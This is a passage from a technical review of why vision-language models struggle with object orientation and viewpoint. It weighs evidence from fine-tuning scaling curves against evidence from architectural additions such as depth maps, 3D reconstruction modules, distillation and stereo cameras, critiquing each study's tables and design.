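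Zhang then examined 3,014 questions about overlapping objects that seven open models answered correctly at first and wrongly after reasoning. In 57 per cent of them, the model wrote a false relation. In another 24 per cent, it wrote a true relation and then drew the wrong conclusion. This was most common when the question reversed the relation. After correctly writing that F was in front of K, models were wrong 29.5 per cent of the time when asked whether K was behind F, but only 2.4 per cent of the time when the question repeated what they had written. Reversing a relation is much simpler than changing the frame of reference, and it needs no further information from the picture.

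The closest test of changing frames of reference is the set of 100 questions in 3DSRBench about an object's own left. All seven models scored below chance when answering directly, at 28 to 41 per cent. Writing out their reasoning first raised scores by an average of 3.5 points, but every model still favoured the wrong side and scored below 50 per cent.

The strongest current models handle written reasoning better, at least on questions about overlap and depth. Zhang found that writing out their reasoning made none of six closed models significantly worse at judging which object was in front. When the picture changed after the models had written their reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon answered from the new picture. The other three answered from what they had written, but Zhang had turned off internal reasoning for those three, so the difference may come from the settings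 rather than the models. These tests didn't ask the closed models which way an object faced. In the optotype study, which did, extended reasoning greatly helped Grok but slightly hurt GPT.

### Which step fails on which task

When a question stays in the camera's frame, such as which way an E points or how far a product has turned, the problem is more likely to be seeing the orientation than working out another view. Trouble seeing orientation also limits comparisons between views. On SSoN, the true camera parameters helped GPT-6 Astra Pro much more with moved objects than with turned ones. When the question is about left and right from someone else's position, most of the models tested have more trouble working out the other view. Some tasks expose both weaknesses. On DORI, even models that judge an object's direction fairly well mostly fail to work out how far it must turn to face another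 object.

A vision encoder that loses geometry, or the positional encoding of image patches, could cause a model to misread a heading, but neither can cause errors on a maze or a string supplied as text. Fixing those errors through architecture would require changing the language model or, as Lee and colleagues did, adding outside code to handle the geometry.

Models plausibly prefer the viewer's frame because captions in their training data often use "left" and "right" from the viewer's perspective. The larger gains of closed models on SpaceCast-Bench also suggest that language models can learn to use geometry given as text, though their developers don't publish enough to separate the effects of data, size and design. Tool use can't show whether data or architecture causes errors in reading the heading, because replacing a VLM's judgement with Orient Anything's changes the encoder, the form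 of the output and the training labels at the same time.

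## Whether more spatial training data closes the gap

Researchers can test the data explanation by training a model on more spatial examples without changing its architecture. If VLMs misjudge orientation and viewpoint because few training examples depend on them, the model should keep improving as more such examples are added. The improvement should also carry over to objects, scenes and question types that weren't in the training data. Otherwise the model may only have learned the patterns of one test.

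A common description of how error falls with data is

E(n) = E∞ + a/n^b

where E(n) is the error after n examples, a and b are positive constants, and E∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. If b is 0.5, each fourfold increase in data halves the part of the error above E∞. A curve that levels off at a high error means that E∞ is high, and the architecture may be the reason. But narrow data, ambiguous questions or training too few of the weights can all have the same effect.

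### A curve that levels off early

The best-known evidence against the data explanation comes from Zhang and colleagues. Their benchmark, MulSeT, has three tasks, each using two views of a computer-generated room. One is to name an object that a black box hides in one view, and another is to pick the object closest to a given one. The third is azimuth transfer, the viewpoint task from their ablations of positional encoding.

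The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 MulSeT examples. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, with the lowest ceiling on azimuth transfer. The model reached higher accuracy with less data when naming the hidden object, perhaps because it can do this by matching objects across the views. The team concludes that more data alone won't be enough and that progress will need changes to the architecture.

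The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. All the rooms come from one simulator, and the curve stops at 10,000 examples, although the team had set aside 30,000 for training. The fine-tuning also changed little of the model. LoRA freezes a d × d weight matrix and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, d × r and r × d, where r is the rank. If d is 4,000, the rank of 8 used here gives 64,000 trainable numbers, 0.4 per cent of the 16 million frozen ones.

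People also get only about half the azimuth-transfer questions right. Two pictures may not contain enough information for a confident answer, so the task is a poor test for a limit specific to VLMs.

A second experiment in the same study avoids some of these problems. The team fine-tuned the same model on up to 90,000 synthetic video questions, with a LoRA rank of 256. They then tested it on VSI-Bench, which has over 5,000 questions about videos of real rooms. The benchmark's relative-direction questions ask where one object is for someone standing at a second object and facing a third, which resembles azimuth transfer. The table gives percentage scores.

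| Training examples | Relative direction | Route planning | Order of appearance | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 38.6 |
| 10,000 | 45.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 | 53.7 |
| 50,000 | 46.0 | 31.9 | 55.3 | 59.2 |
| 90,000 | 46.5 | 31.9 | 53.8 | 63.2 |

The first 10,000 examples produced 6.4 of the 7.0 points gained on relative direction, and the next 80,000 added almost nothing. Counting kept improving under the same conditions, so the model was still able to learn. This is better evidence of a plateau than the MulSeT curve, but it concerns only viewpoint. In both tasks, the question names the object that the imagined person faces, so the model never has to judge from the picture which way something is turned.

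### A few hundred examples

Wasi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 560 of the 1,400 questions in SPATIALAB, their benchmark of cluttered real-world images, and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy on orientation questions rose from 23.3 to 36.7 per cent with multiple-choice options, but only from 39.7 to 42.2 per cent without them. The test set had about 120 orientation questions, so the model answered about 16 more correctly with options and about three more without them.

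The team argues that tuning taught the model to handle answer options instead of space. Performance on open-ended questions rose slightly overall, from 34.4 to 35.5 per cent, and fell in only two of the six categories, relative position and size. These figures don't show the sharp drop in open-ended performance that the team describes.

The inconsistent baselines are a bigger problem. In the study's main comparison, the untuned model scored 41.4 per cent on multiple choice and 12.9 per cent on open answers. In the tuning experiment, the same untuned model started at 25.6 and 34.4 per cent. The tuning experiment tested on 60 per cent of the questions, but that can't plausibly explain such large differences, so the model must have been prompted or scored differently. Even after tuning, its multiple-choice score was below its untuned score in the main comparison. The experiment is therefore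 weak evidence for either side.

### Training on orientation itself

DORI is a more relevant test because all its questions are about orientation. Tasnim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B with LoRA on 27,000 DORI questions. The model's accuracy rose by 37 to 43 percentage points on 7,000 other DORI questions.

Some of the largest gains came on tasks that much stronger models fail. In a related tuning run, the model scored 56.5 per cent on questions about how far one object must turn to face another, compared with 10.5 for GPT-5-mini and 8.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. It scored 69.5 per cent on questions about how far an object had turned between two images, compared with 16.9 for the untuned model in the main comparison. An ordinary three-billion-parameter VLM can evidently learn to answer such questions without a new encoder.

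Other tasks barely improved. The score for the exact angles of a compound rotation reached only 14.9 per cent. Although the score for the rough direction an object faces rose from 23.4 to 75.0 per cent, the score for its precise direction fell from 3.1 to 2.5 per cent. Guessing would give 19.8 per cent on the precise question, so the model was probably making a systematic mistake with the answer options or their format.

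The gains on DORI's questions may also exaggerate what the model learned. The 27,000 training questions and 7,000 test questions together make up the whole benchmark, which has about two and a half questions per image. Unless the split kept all the questions about an image together, many test images also appeared in training. Results on other benchmarks are therefore more informative. The table gives percentage scores on three that the tuning data didn't include: 3DSRBench, BLINK (a test of visual perception) and SAT.

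| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3DSRBench: orientation | 32.5 | 38.6 |
| 3DSRBench: which side of one object faces another? | 11.4 | 14.0 |
| 3DSRBench: are two objects parallel? | 11.4 | 38.1 |
| 3DSRBench: do two objects face the same way? | 46.8 | 50.3 |
| BLINK: reasoning across views | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| BLINK: matching points | 25.3 | 26.5 |
| BLINK: relative depth | 64.1 | 65.3 |
| SAT | 51.3 | 63.3 |

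The team reports gains of "up to 27%" on other benchmarks, but that figure comes from a single question, about parallel objects, and the median gain is about three points. The model initially scored 11.4% on that question, so part of the jump may come from correcting a tendency to give the wrong answer. Still, every score rose, including the one for orientation, so training on orientation did carry over to new questions, though mostly by a small amount.

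### Hundreds of thousands of spatial questions

Much larger datasets exist, but few of their questions are about which way an object faces. SpatialVLM's two billion questions included none. *From Flatland to Space* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPAR-7M, which has seven million questions of 33 types about more than 4,000 indoor scenes. Their topics include depth, distance, the relative positions of objects, camera movement and views from imagined positions. Software derived the answers from 3D scans and models of the rooms.

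InternVL2.5-8B was further trained on two million examples, 800,000 of them from SPAR-7M and the rest from general data. On SPAR-7M's own benchmark, its accuracy at judging how the camera had moved rose from 28 to 73 per cent, above the 64 per cent that people scored on a small sample. On four tasks that require judging the scene from an imagined position, the trained model averaged 48 per cent, compared with about 25 for guessing and 68 for people.

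A third result comes from a task in which the model estimates the change of viewpoint between images in numbers, with more credit for closer estimates. Training raised its score from 6.3 to 37.1, still far below the 59.0 it would get by always giving the most common answer without looking at the images. People scored 61.0, only slightly above that baseline.

The team tested whether the training carried over by comparing this model with a copy trained on two million general examples. The comparison matters because extra training of either kind lowered some scores.

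| Test | Original model (%) | General data only (%) | With SPAR-7M (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench 3D | 78.5 | 64.8 | 89.1 |
| VSI-Bench | 32.4 | 24.5 | 41.1 |
| 3DSRBench | 58.3 | 55.3 | 57.5 |
| BLINK | 46.6 | 42.4 | 43.9 |

Scores improved greatly on CV-Bench 3D, which mostly tests which objects are nearer. Accuracy rose from 62 to 80 per cent even on street scenes, although all the spatial training data came from indoors. On 3DSRBench, which includes orientation, the model trained with spatial data scored about two points higher than the copy trained with general data, but slightly lower than before the training.

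Even the gain in judging depth may partly reflect a shortcut. In photographs taken from eye level, more distant objects on the ground usually appear higher in the picture. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) finds that CV-Bench 3D and another common benchmark contain mostly examples that fit this pattern. A model could do well on them by using height in the image, without being better at judging depth.

### Four million examples and a trainable encoder

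For *Visual Spatial Tuning*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a larger and more varied dataset, with 4.1 million examples of 19 kinds. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on it, along with general data, and unlike in the MulSeT experiment, they also trained the vision encoder. Some examples describe camera movements, with rotations given as three angles. Others describe boxes around objects, using nine numbers for position, size and orientation. The team argues that VLMs can gain strong spatial abilities without a special 3D encoder.

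They also trained each model on a third of the mixture, which shows the effect of tripling the data. Each cell in the table gives the model's percentage score before tuning, with a third of the data, and with all of it. MMSI-Bench tests reasoning across several images.

| Model size | 3DSRBench | MMSI-Bench | BLINK | VSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 50.2 → 54.0 → 54.1 | 26.5 → 31.3 → 30.2 | 47.6 → 55.6 → 59.1 | 29.6 → 54.7 → 57.9 |
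| 7 billion | 53.2 → 53.5 → 54.6 | 25.9 → 31.9 → 32.0 | 56.4 → 58.3 → 62.1 | 38.9 → 57.0 → 60.6 |
| 32 billion | 56.7 → 55.7 → 56.1 | 27.7 → 36.9 → 36.0 | 59.9 → 61.4 → 65.4 | 40.9 → 57.1 → 58.7 |

Tripling the data raised scores by about four points on BLINK and two to four on VSI-Bench, but hardly changed them on 3DSRBench or MMSI-Bench. The largest model scored slightly lower on 3DSRBench than it had before any spatial training. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.1 points on 3DSRBench. If it gained the same from each further tripling, another ten points would take about nine more triplings, or 20,000 times as much data. Two measurements can't establish such a trend, and an average score can hide a change on the orientation questions. Still, these results give little reason to expect that more of this data mixture would close the gap.

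Changing the kind of training helped more. Training on 135,000 examples that included written spatial reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training favours those that score well, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's 3DSRBench score from 54.6 to 60.1 per cent. The architecture was unchanged, so the earlier plateau was not its limit. In SSoN's small fine-tuning experiment, training with explanations also helped much more than training on answer letters alone.

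On the relative-direction questions in VSI-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.8 per cent after training on the 4.1 million examples, about nine points above the 90,000-example plateau. Model size mattered too, as the 3-billion version reached only 46.0. The gain from training is uncertain because the reported baselines differ. Yang and colleagues give the untuned 7-billion model 24.5 per cent, which implies a gain of about 31 points, but the MulSeT study measured 39.5 for the same model, which implies about 16.

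Simulated data with movement hasn't had a comparable effect. SAT is also a training set, generated in simulators so that its questions could cover moving scenes. SAT-7B, a model trained on it, scored 41.1 per cent on relative direction, roughly the same as the general video model LLaVA-Video-7B, which scored 42.4 per cent.

### Why similar examples help most

*Visual Spatial Tuning* also added its data to a 3-billion-parameter model one kind at a time. Single-image data raised the score on CV-Bench 3D from 72.6 to 93.4 per cent, but on 3DSRBench only from 50.5 to 53.2. Multi-image data raised scores on BLINK and MMSI-Bench by four or five points and left those on the single-image tests almost unchanged. Neither kind raised the VSI-Bench score above 40 per cent, but adding spatial video data then raised it from 38.1 to 54.7, although video makes up only 2.1 per cent of the full dataset, or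 about 86,000 examples.

The videos raised scores on VSI-Bench partly because they resemble the test. VSI-Bench takes its videos from three collections of scanned rooms, and the training data use the same three. The spatial video data also include questions about counting objects and the order in which they appear, two skills VSI-Bench tests. Adding these videos slightly lowered scores on BLINK and MMSI-Bench.

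*Learning Multi-View Spatial Reasoning from Cross-View Relations* (2026) found the same limit in existing spatial models. On its test of relations between views, three models built for spatial reasoning scored between 30.4 and 35.8 per cent, below the 36.8 per cent scored by Qwen3-VL-2B, a small general-purpose model. Their training on other spatial datasets did not help them on this test.

Training on more questions of the right kind kept improving accuracy. When the same study increased its training data from 100,000 to 500,000 examples, Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy at locating a viewpoint rose from 57.7 to 88.0 per cent. This small model's architecture had therefore not limited it to the accuracy it reached at 100,000 examples, well beyond the 10,000 where the MulSeT curve ended. The extra examples came from the same source as the first 100,000, so the result only concerns learning one family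 of questions well. The block-counting experiment in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) showed that such learning can be narrow, as the model that had learned to count colours still struggled to name the most common ones.

Some errors may remain however much data a model gets. *VIEW2SPACE* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-2B and 4B on between 1,000 and 300,000 examples with written reasoning tied to visual evidence. More data helped across a wide range of difficulty, but performance fell sharply at every training set size once most of the key evidence was out of view. If the images don't show what the question depends on, neither more training data nor a better encoder can supply it.

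### The price in general ability

Adding spatial data can also weaken a model's other skills. In work by Yang and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge and reasoning with images, fell from 58.6 to 50.6 per cent after the first stage of training. Most of their other general scores stayed about the same, and they describe their training as free of such side effects. *Cambrian-S* (2025), which introduced a spatial video dataset called VSI-590K, examines a similar trade-off between spatial skill and general video understanding.

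Lower scores on other tasks matter for the data explanation because they limit how far developers can raise the share of spatial examples. In the SPAR-7M experiments, raising the share from 40 to 60 per cent, again with two million examples in total, improved scores on the harder SPAR tasks by two to four points but lowered the CV-Bench 2D score by about one.

### Does the plateau survive larger and more varied data?

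The studies differ too much in design for their curves to be combined directly. The table compares the main studies, with 3DSRBench as the external test where possible.

| Training data | Spatial examples | Orientation and viewpoint content | Parts trained | Outside test | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MulSeT | Up to 10,000 | One viewpoint task of three | Small added weights | None | – |
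| DORI | 27,000 | All orientation | Added weights | 3DSRBench, orientation only | +6.1 |
| SPAR-7M | 800,000 | Some camera and viewpoint tasks | Model, including encoder | 3DSRBench, against general data | +2.2 |
| Visual Spatial Tuning, 7 billion | 4.1 million | Object boxes with angles, camera movement | Model, including encoder | 3DSRBench | +1.4 |

Of the three outside gains, the largest came from DORI, which has the fewest examples but the most about orientation. The smallest came from the largest dataset. The models and scoring differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the view that the content of the data matters more than the volume.

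More and broader training data can overcome the early plateau on questions like those in training. Accuracy at locating viewpoints kept rising up to 500,000 examples, and broader data raised accuracy on relative direction to 55.8 per cent, well above the level where it had stalled with 90,000 synthetic examples. But VLM-3R, a model of similar size with an added 3D encoder, scored 80.5 per cent on the same relative-direction questions, even though Yang and colleagues had included two thirds of its training data in their video set.

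Performance on new kinds of question has so far plateaued. Tripling a training mixture of millions of examples barely changed scores on 3DSRBench and MMSI-Bench. However, *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) reports early signs that several existing models generalise beyond the trained tasks after training on eight million varied spatial examples. It also examines the risks of overfitting and of shortcuts through language.

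More training data has also raised scores for pose, but those scores don't fully measure orientation. Yang and colleagues' models write out the nine numbers that define an object's box as text. They were scored on average precision, which rewards finding objects with boxes that overlap the true ones. Tripling the data raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on photographs of rooms from 24.2 to 28.0. When the overlap had to be at least half the two boxes' combined volume, the score rose only from 5.4 to 7.7. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model can tell which way a chair faces, because a box turned by 180° about its vertical axis fills exactly the same space.

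Training on the large mixtures therefore only partly tests the data explanation for orientation. The first Orient Anything was trained on about two million images labelled with an object's orientation, roughly 70 times the number of training questions in DORI. The closest equivalent for a VLM is Liang and colleagues' set of 718,000 orientation questions. Their model scored only 40 per cent on orientation in a separate benchmark, even with changes to the output and the loss.

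## Whether a different architecture closes the gap when the data stay the same

If architecture is the main cause, a better design should raise scores clearly even when the training data stay the same. This is hard to check from published results, because most new spatial models combine new parts with new data. If S is a model's score, the improvement that a paper reports is the sum of two differences:

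S(new design, new data) − S(old design, old data) = [S(old design, new data) − S(old design, old data)] + [S(new design, new data) − S(old design, new data)]

To measure the effect of the design alone, researchers have to train both the old and new designs on the new data and compare the results. Several teams have done so.

### Four encoders in one model

Alam and colleagues kept the VLM's training data and language model fixed. They built versions of LLaVA-1.5 with four encoders: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, which was trained with a generative objective. They trained each version once with ordinary one-dimensional positions and once with 2D-RoPE, which encodes each patch's row and column.

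The table gives percentage scores without and then with 2D-RoPE. The CLIP-blind pairs are Tong and colleagues' test, apparently scored here by individual question instead of by pair. In VSR, the model judges whether a statement about a photograph is true, so guessing would score 50 per cent. TopViewRS uses views from above. For comparison, the table also includes Qwen2.5-VL, which differs in both design and data.

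| Encoder | CLIP-blind pairs | CV-Bench 2D | VSR | TopViewRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.7 → 51.3 | 49.0 → 44.3 | 55.8 → 57.2 | 38.4 → 28.3 |
| SigLIP | 43.3 → 50.7 | 41.2 → 42.5 | 54.9 → 57.7 | 34.9 → 29.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | 42.7 → 48.0 | 44.2 → 41.5 | 52.7 → 56.5 | 37.1 → 33.0 |
| AIMv2 | 51.3 → 56.0 | 46.6 → 43.2 | 56.2 → 60.3 | 33.9 → 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 77.0 | 75.4 | 89.1 | 45.6 |

On VSR, the best variant scored 60.3 per cent and the unmodified model 55.8. The published percentages fit a test of 1,222 statements, so the best variant answered 55 more correctly. This improvement closes less than a seventh of the gap between the unmodified model and Qwen2.5-VL. That gap doesn't prove that data are responsible, since Qwen2.5-VL also has a different encoder, language model and positional encoding.

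Some of the paper's conclusions don't match its own table. In the LLaVA results, the unmodified CLIP version beat every variant on CV-Bench 2D, TopViewRS and the CLIP-blind pairs. Alam and colleagues write that AIMv2 gave the best LLaVA score on CV-Bench 2D and that SigLIP 2 gave the best on TopViewRS, but this is true only if the unmodified model is left out. AIMv2's clearest success was on a counting test, where it scored 73.9 per cent and CLIP scored 46.8.

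They also conclude that training encoders with denser or generative objectives can improve spatial performance. AIMv2's results give this some support, but SigLIP 2's don't. Despite its broader training objective, SigLIP 2 scored below the original SigLIP on four of the seven tests.

With all four encoders, 2D-RoPE raised the VSR score by 1.4 to 4.1 points but lowered the scores on TopViewRS and both counting tests. This is roughly what would be expected from Zhang and colleagues' ablation, since the models they tested got most of their information about layout from the encoder's own positional encoding.

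Low image resolution may have hidden a larger benefit. Every image was reduced to 256 by 256 pixels, and small details such as headlights can disappear at that size. Alam and colleagues list resolution as an untested confound. The unmodified model scored only 33.2 per cent on GQA, where Qi and colleagues measured 61.4 per cent for LLaVA-1.5. The small images, the training or the form of the answers may have lowered the scores of the whole group.

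The experiment therefore shows that changing the encoder or adding 2D-RoPE isn't enough to fix LLaVA-1.5 when its training data stay the same. It is weaker evidence about what a better encoder could do in a stronger model. It also provides little evidence about orientation, because only some of the CLIP-blind pairs test it.

### Retraining the encoder

A smaller change is to keep the encoder's design but train its weights on the spatial data. Chen and colleagues tested this with SpatialVLM. After 110,000 training steps, they continued training in two separate runs of 70,000 steps, one with the encoder frozen and the other with it still being trained. The table shows how often the two models' estimates of distance and size fell within each range.

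| Estimate, as a share of the true value | Frozen encoder (%) | Retrained encoder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 200 per cent | 34.9 | 37.2 |
| 67 to 150 per cent | 9.3 | 10.7 |
| 90 to 110 per cent | 5.6 | 8.4 |

The team suggests that contrastive pretraining loses fine spatial detail. The result is some evidence for this, but the difference could easily be chance. The test had only 215 questions, so 5.6 and 8.4 per cent are about 12 and 18 answers.

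Both runs used the same encoder design, so an improvement, if reliable, would mean that this design can represent more geometry than its pretrained weights do. The cause would then be the encoder's earlier training data and objective, not its architecture.

### Adding parts that supply geometry

Other teams keep the encoder and add a separate source of geometry. *SpatialRGPT* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) adds depth. An existing model estimates a relative depth map, which shows what is nearer but not its distance in metres. The VLM's image encoder processes the map as if it were another picture, and an extra connector converts the result into inputs for the language model. This connector starts with a copy of the ordinary connector's weights and is trained only on spatial questions.

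*HiSpatial* (Liang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) supplies a VLM with positions in metres. A model called MoGe-2 estimates three coordinates for every pixel, and a small trainable layer converts them into one vector per patch. The VLM joins each vector to the matching one from its SigLIP encoder.

For video, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-3R*, used a reconstruction model called CUT3R. It works through the video frame by frame, keeping a running record of the scene, and produces vectors that describe the scene's 3D structure and the camera's pose. An attention layer adds this information to the encoder's vectors H:

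H′ = H + softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The layer computes Q from H, and K and V from CUT3R's vectors. Each row of Q and K has length d. The layer can therefore give each patch the geometry most relevant to it, and adding H preserves the patch's appearance. CUT3R and the vision encoder stay frozen during training.

All three teams also trained a version on the same data without the extra geometry. The table compares this version with the starting model and the full model. Higher numbers are better except in the angular error row.

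| Model and test | Starting model | New data only | New data and geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialRGPT: relations (%) | 40.5 | 89.8 | 91.8 |
| SpatialRGPT: error in direction between objects | 79.8° | 17.1° | 15.4° |
| HiSpatial: distances and sizes (%) | – | 74.2 | 82.0 |
| HiSpatial: 3DSRBench (%) | 8.2 | 64.3 | 63.8 |
| VLM-3R: VSI-Bench average | 35.6 | 57.7 | 60.9 |
| VLM-3R: relative direction (%) | 42.4 | 68.9 | 80.5 |

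Wherever the table allows a comparison, the data made a larger difference than the added geometry. In SpatialRGPT, 8.7 million spatial questions raised the score on relations by 49 points, and depth added two more points, or 13 of the 657 test questions. Some of the 49-point gain could come from learning to answer in the expected form rather than learning about space, because the scoring counted a missing answer as wrong.

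Depth information helped Cheng and colleagues' model most on tasks that depend on depth. Accuracy on "behind" and "in front" rose from 87.3 to 91.8 per cent, and the share of direct-distance estimates within 25 per cent of the true value rose from 35.1 to 41.2 per cent. The corresponding share for width estimates fell slightly.

The angular error in the table measures error in the direction from one object to another, such as "at one o'clock", not in an object's orientation. The model couldn't learn an object's heading from the team's training data because the boxes around objects were always aligned with the scene's axes. Cheng and colleagues explain that tilted boxes would have required precise pose estimates, which no existing tool could supply for all kinds of object.

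### Effects on orientation and viewpoint

HiSpatial is more relevant to orientation. Its two billion training questions include some about which way objects face, with labels from Orient Anything V2, and some posed from an imagined viewpoint. Without the coordinate map, the three-billion-parameter model scored 64.3 per cent on 3DSRBench, compared with 57.3 per cent for the best general model in the comparison, the 14-billion version of InternVL3.5. Adding the map lowered HiSpatial's score by half a point, although it had raised accuracy on distances and sizes by almost eight points.

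This contrast makes sense. A single photograph leaves the scale of a scene uncertain, and coordinates in metres help to settle it. When Liang and colleagues used a relative depth map instead, accuracy on distances and sizes rose by only about one point. A chair's orientation doesn't depend on its size in metres, and to judge it the model still has to recognise the chair's front. But the total score on 3DSRBench also covers other topics, so it could hide a small change on the orientation questions.

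The content of the data mattered much more for the hardest 3DSRBench questions, which require reasoning about the scene beyond what is directly visible. Liang and colleagues removed the training questions about depth and about the position, size and orientation of single objects, and replaced them with general questions. They kept the number of other spatial examples the same, but accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 65.1 to 51.4 per cent. The model evidently used what it had learned from simpler questions to answer the harder ones.

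The best evidence that a different architecture helps is VLM-3R's result on VSI-Bench's relative-direction questions. Training LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B on over 200,000 spatial questions raised its score from 42.4 to 68.9 per cent, and adding reconstructed 3D geometry raised it by another 11.6 points. The same addition changed scores on the other seven tasks by between −1.6 and +5.8 points, so it helped most with the task that depends most on changing viewpoint.

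The training videos came from the same collections as the test videos, as with Yang and colleagues' data, but Fan and colleagues followed each collection's official split between training and test scenes. VSI-Bench scores can still overstate the ability of models trained for it. According to *Structured 3D Scene Representations Improve VLM Spatial Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuned models lose about a tenth of their accuracy on a debiased version of the benchmark. The comparison between the two trained versions is fairer, since both had the same advantage.

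Fan and colleagues also tested whether models could tell which way the camera had moved. VLM-3R scored 60.6 per cent, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B 49.8 and people 95.1. They don't report a score on this task for a version trained on the same data without the geometry, so the effect of the design is unknown.

Adding a geometry encoder doesn't guarantee that the skill carries over to new settings. On OST-Bench, which tests an agent exploring a scene, VLM-3R scored 42.9 per cent and its base model 39.3. Spatial-MLLM, another VLM with a geometry encoder, scored 26.8, eight points below its base model.

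### The 3D data inside a module

Even these comparisons don't hold all the data constant. A module such as CUT3R is already trained on 3D data, so adding it gives the VLM both new layers and what the module learned from that data. A gain could come from either.

Fan and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effect of the new layers from the effect of what the module had already learned. They kept the attention layer that combines the two sets of vectors but replaced the geometry features with ordinary 2D image features. The table shows the average score on VSI-Bench.

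| Version, all trained on the same questions | Average |
|---|---|
| No added layers | 57.7 |
| Added layers with 2D features | 58.1 |
| Added layers with explicit 3D points | 57.9 |
| Geometry without camera pose | 59.1 |
| Geometry without scene structure | 59.5 |
| Full model | 60.9 |

The added layers alone account for about 0.4 of the 3.2 points gained, and the rest depends on the geometric content of CUT3R's vectors. Explicit 3D points helped much less than the vectors, so the form of that content matters too. The paper's text gives the score without camera pose as 50.09, but the table gives 59.09. The figure in the text is probably a misprint, and it would make camera pose look like by far the most important part.

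Fan and colleagues give only the average for the version with 2D features, so it isn't clear whether the 11.6-point gain on relative direction divides the same way. The experiment also can't separate the effect of CUT3R's design from that of its training data. CUT3R's running record of the scene may combine frames better, or an ordinary encoder might do as well after training on the same 3D scenes.

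Orient Anything V2 provides related evidence on orientation itself. Its accuracy fell sharply when it was trained on the same pose labels without VGGT's pretrained weights, so an architecture designed for geometry helped little without pretraining. But large transformers often need some pretraining, so this doesn't prove that the pretraining had to use 3D data.

None of these three studies fully separates the effect of training data from that of architecture. To do that, researchers would have to train an ordinary encoder on the module's 3D data and compare it with the module inside the same VLM.

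The same kind of outside model can also supply both the training data and the added input. Cheng and colleagues used a depth estimator to create their training answers, so even the version without depth input had learned from estimated depths. This may be one reason adding a depth map helped so little. In HiSpatial, MoGe-2 provided both the input coordinate map and the 3D positions used to create many of the training answers.

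### Teaching geometry to the existing encoder

*GeoWorld-VLM* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's internal vectors, instead of adding a permanent module. The teacher is a video world model, which predicts how a scene would look as the camera moves. It receives a photograph, a short text prompt and a random camera path. The VLM receives only the photograph, and training adjusts its encoder and connector to bring their output closer to the teacher's vectors.

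If u is the VLM's output and v is the teacher's, each converted to a common format by a small extra network, the alignment loss is

1 − (u · v)/(|u| |v|)

The first loss is zero when the two vectors point the same way. A second loss keeps the VLM's image vectors close to their original values, so that the frozen language model can still use them. A third rewards correct answers to spatial questions. After training, the researchers remove the teacher and the extra networks, which leaves the VLM's architecture unchanged.

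The comparison includes fine-tuning without a teacher on the same questions, and distillation from DINOv3, an encoder for still images. The first two columns give overall percentage scores on What'sUp and VSR combined. The last two are for EmbSpatial, which tests relations such as "left", "under" and "far".

| Training | Gemma 4 | InternVL3.5-2B | Gemma 4, EmbSpatial | InternVL3.5-2B, EmbSpatial |
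|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 57.1 | 60.6 | 52.7 |
| Questions only | 62.7 | 58.1 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| With DINOv3 as teacher | 64.4 | 54.8 | 75.9 | 79.1 |
| With world model as teacher | 65.5 | 61.7 | 78.8 | 79.7 |

On EmbSpatial, fine-tuning on the questions alone produced most of the gain, and the world model added less than two points. On the combined test, the world model added about three points for each VLM. Part of that may come from the loss that preserves the original vectors, since fine-tuning on the questions alone omitted both this loss and the world model.

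The choice of settings probably makes the world model look better than it is. Gu and colleagues took vectors from the teacher's 24th layer after two steps of video generation. With Gemma 4, using the 23rd or 25th layer instead gave about 63.1 on the combined test, close to the 62.7 from the questions alone. Using three generation steps gave 60.2, below the original model's score. The team compared these settings on the same test they used for the headline result, which favours settings that scored well by chance.

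GeoWorld-VLM shows that a model can learn somewhat better spatial features from a different training signal, with no change to its architecture. But like the added modules, the teacher model also adds knowledge from its own training data. The tests cover relations between objects, with no separate scores for the direction an object faces.

### Using two cameras

A different kind of redesign gives the model information that a single photograph lacks. Xu (2026), in *StereoVLM*, uses two calibrated cameras, meaning that their lens settings and relative position are known. A point appears at slightly different places in the two pictures, and the size of this shift, called disparity, depends on depth:

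Z = fB/d

Here Z is the depth in metres, f the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras in metres and d the disparity in pixels. With f = 500 and cameras 10 centimetres apart, a mug 4 metres away has a disparity of 12.5 pixels, and a lamp 5 metres away has a disparity of 10 pixels.

StereoVLM first learns to match points between stereo images and estimate disparity, then to work out depth using the camera calibration, and finally to answer questions about the scene. Training on disparity carried over to new environments much better than training on depth directly. This may be because disparity can be measured from the images alone, whereas depth also depends on the cameras.

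The eight-billion-parameter version estimates depth with 95.17 per cent accuracy, on a measure that normally counts an estimate as correct if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. It averages 66.98 on the questions about objects in Xu's own benchmark. Tests that interfered with the input indicate that the model uses the geometry between the two views, rather than benefiting only from extra image vectors. The staged training also raised scores on five spatial benchmarks by an average of 3.54 points.

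These results don't show that a new architecture would help with the same data, because the second camera changes the input and the staged training adds new labels. The published summary gives no separate score for orientation. Accurate depth should help the model find the line along which a car is parked, but the model would still have to recognise which end is the front.

### Supplying geometry without a new design

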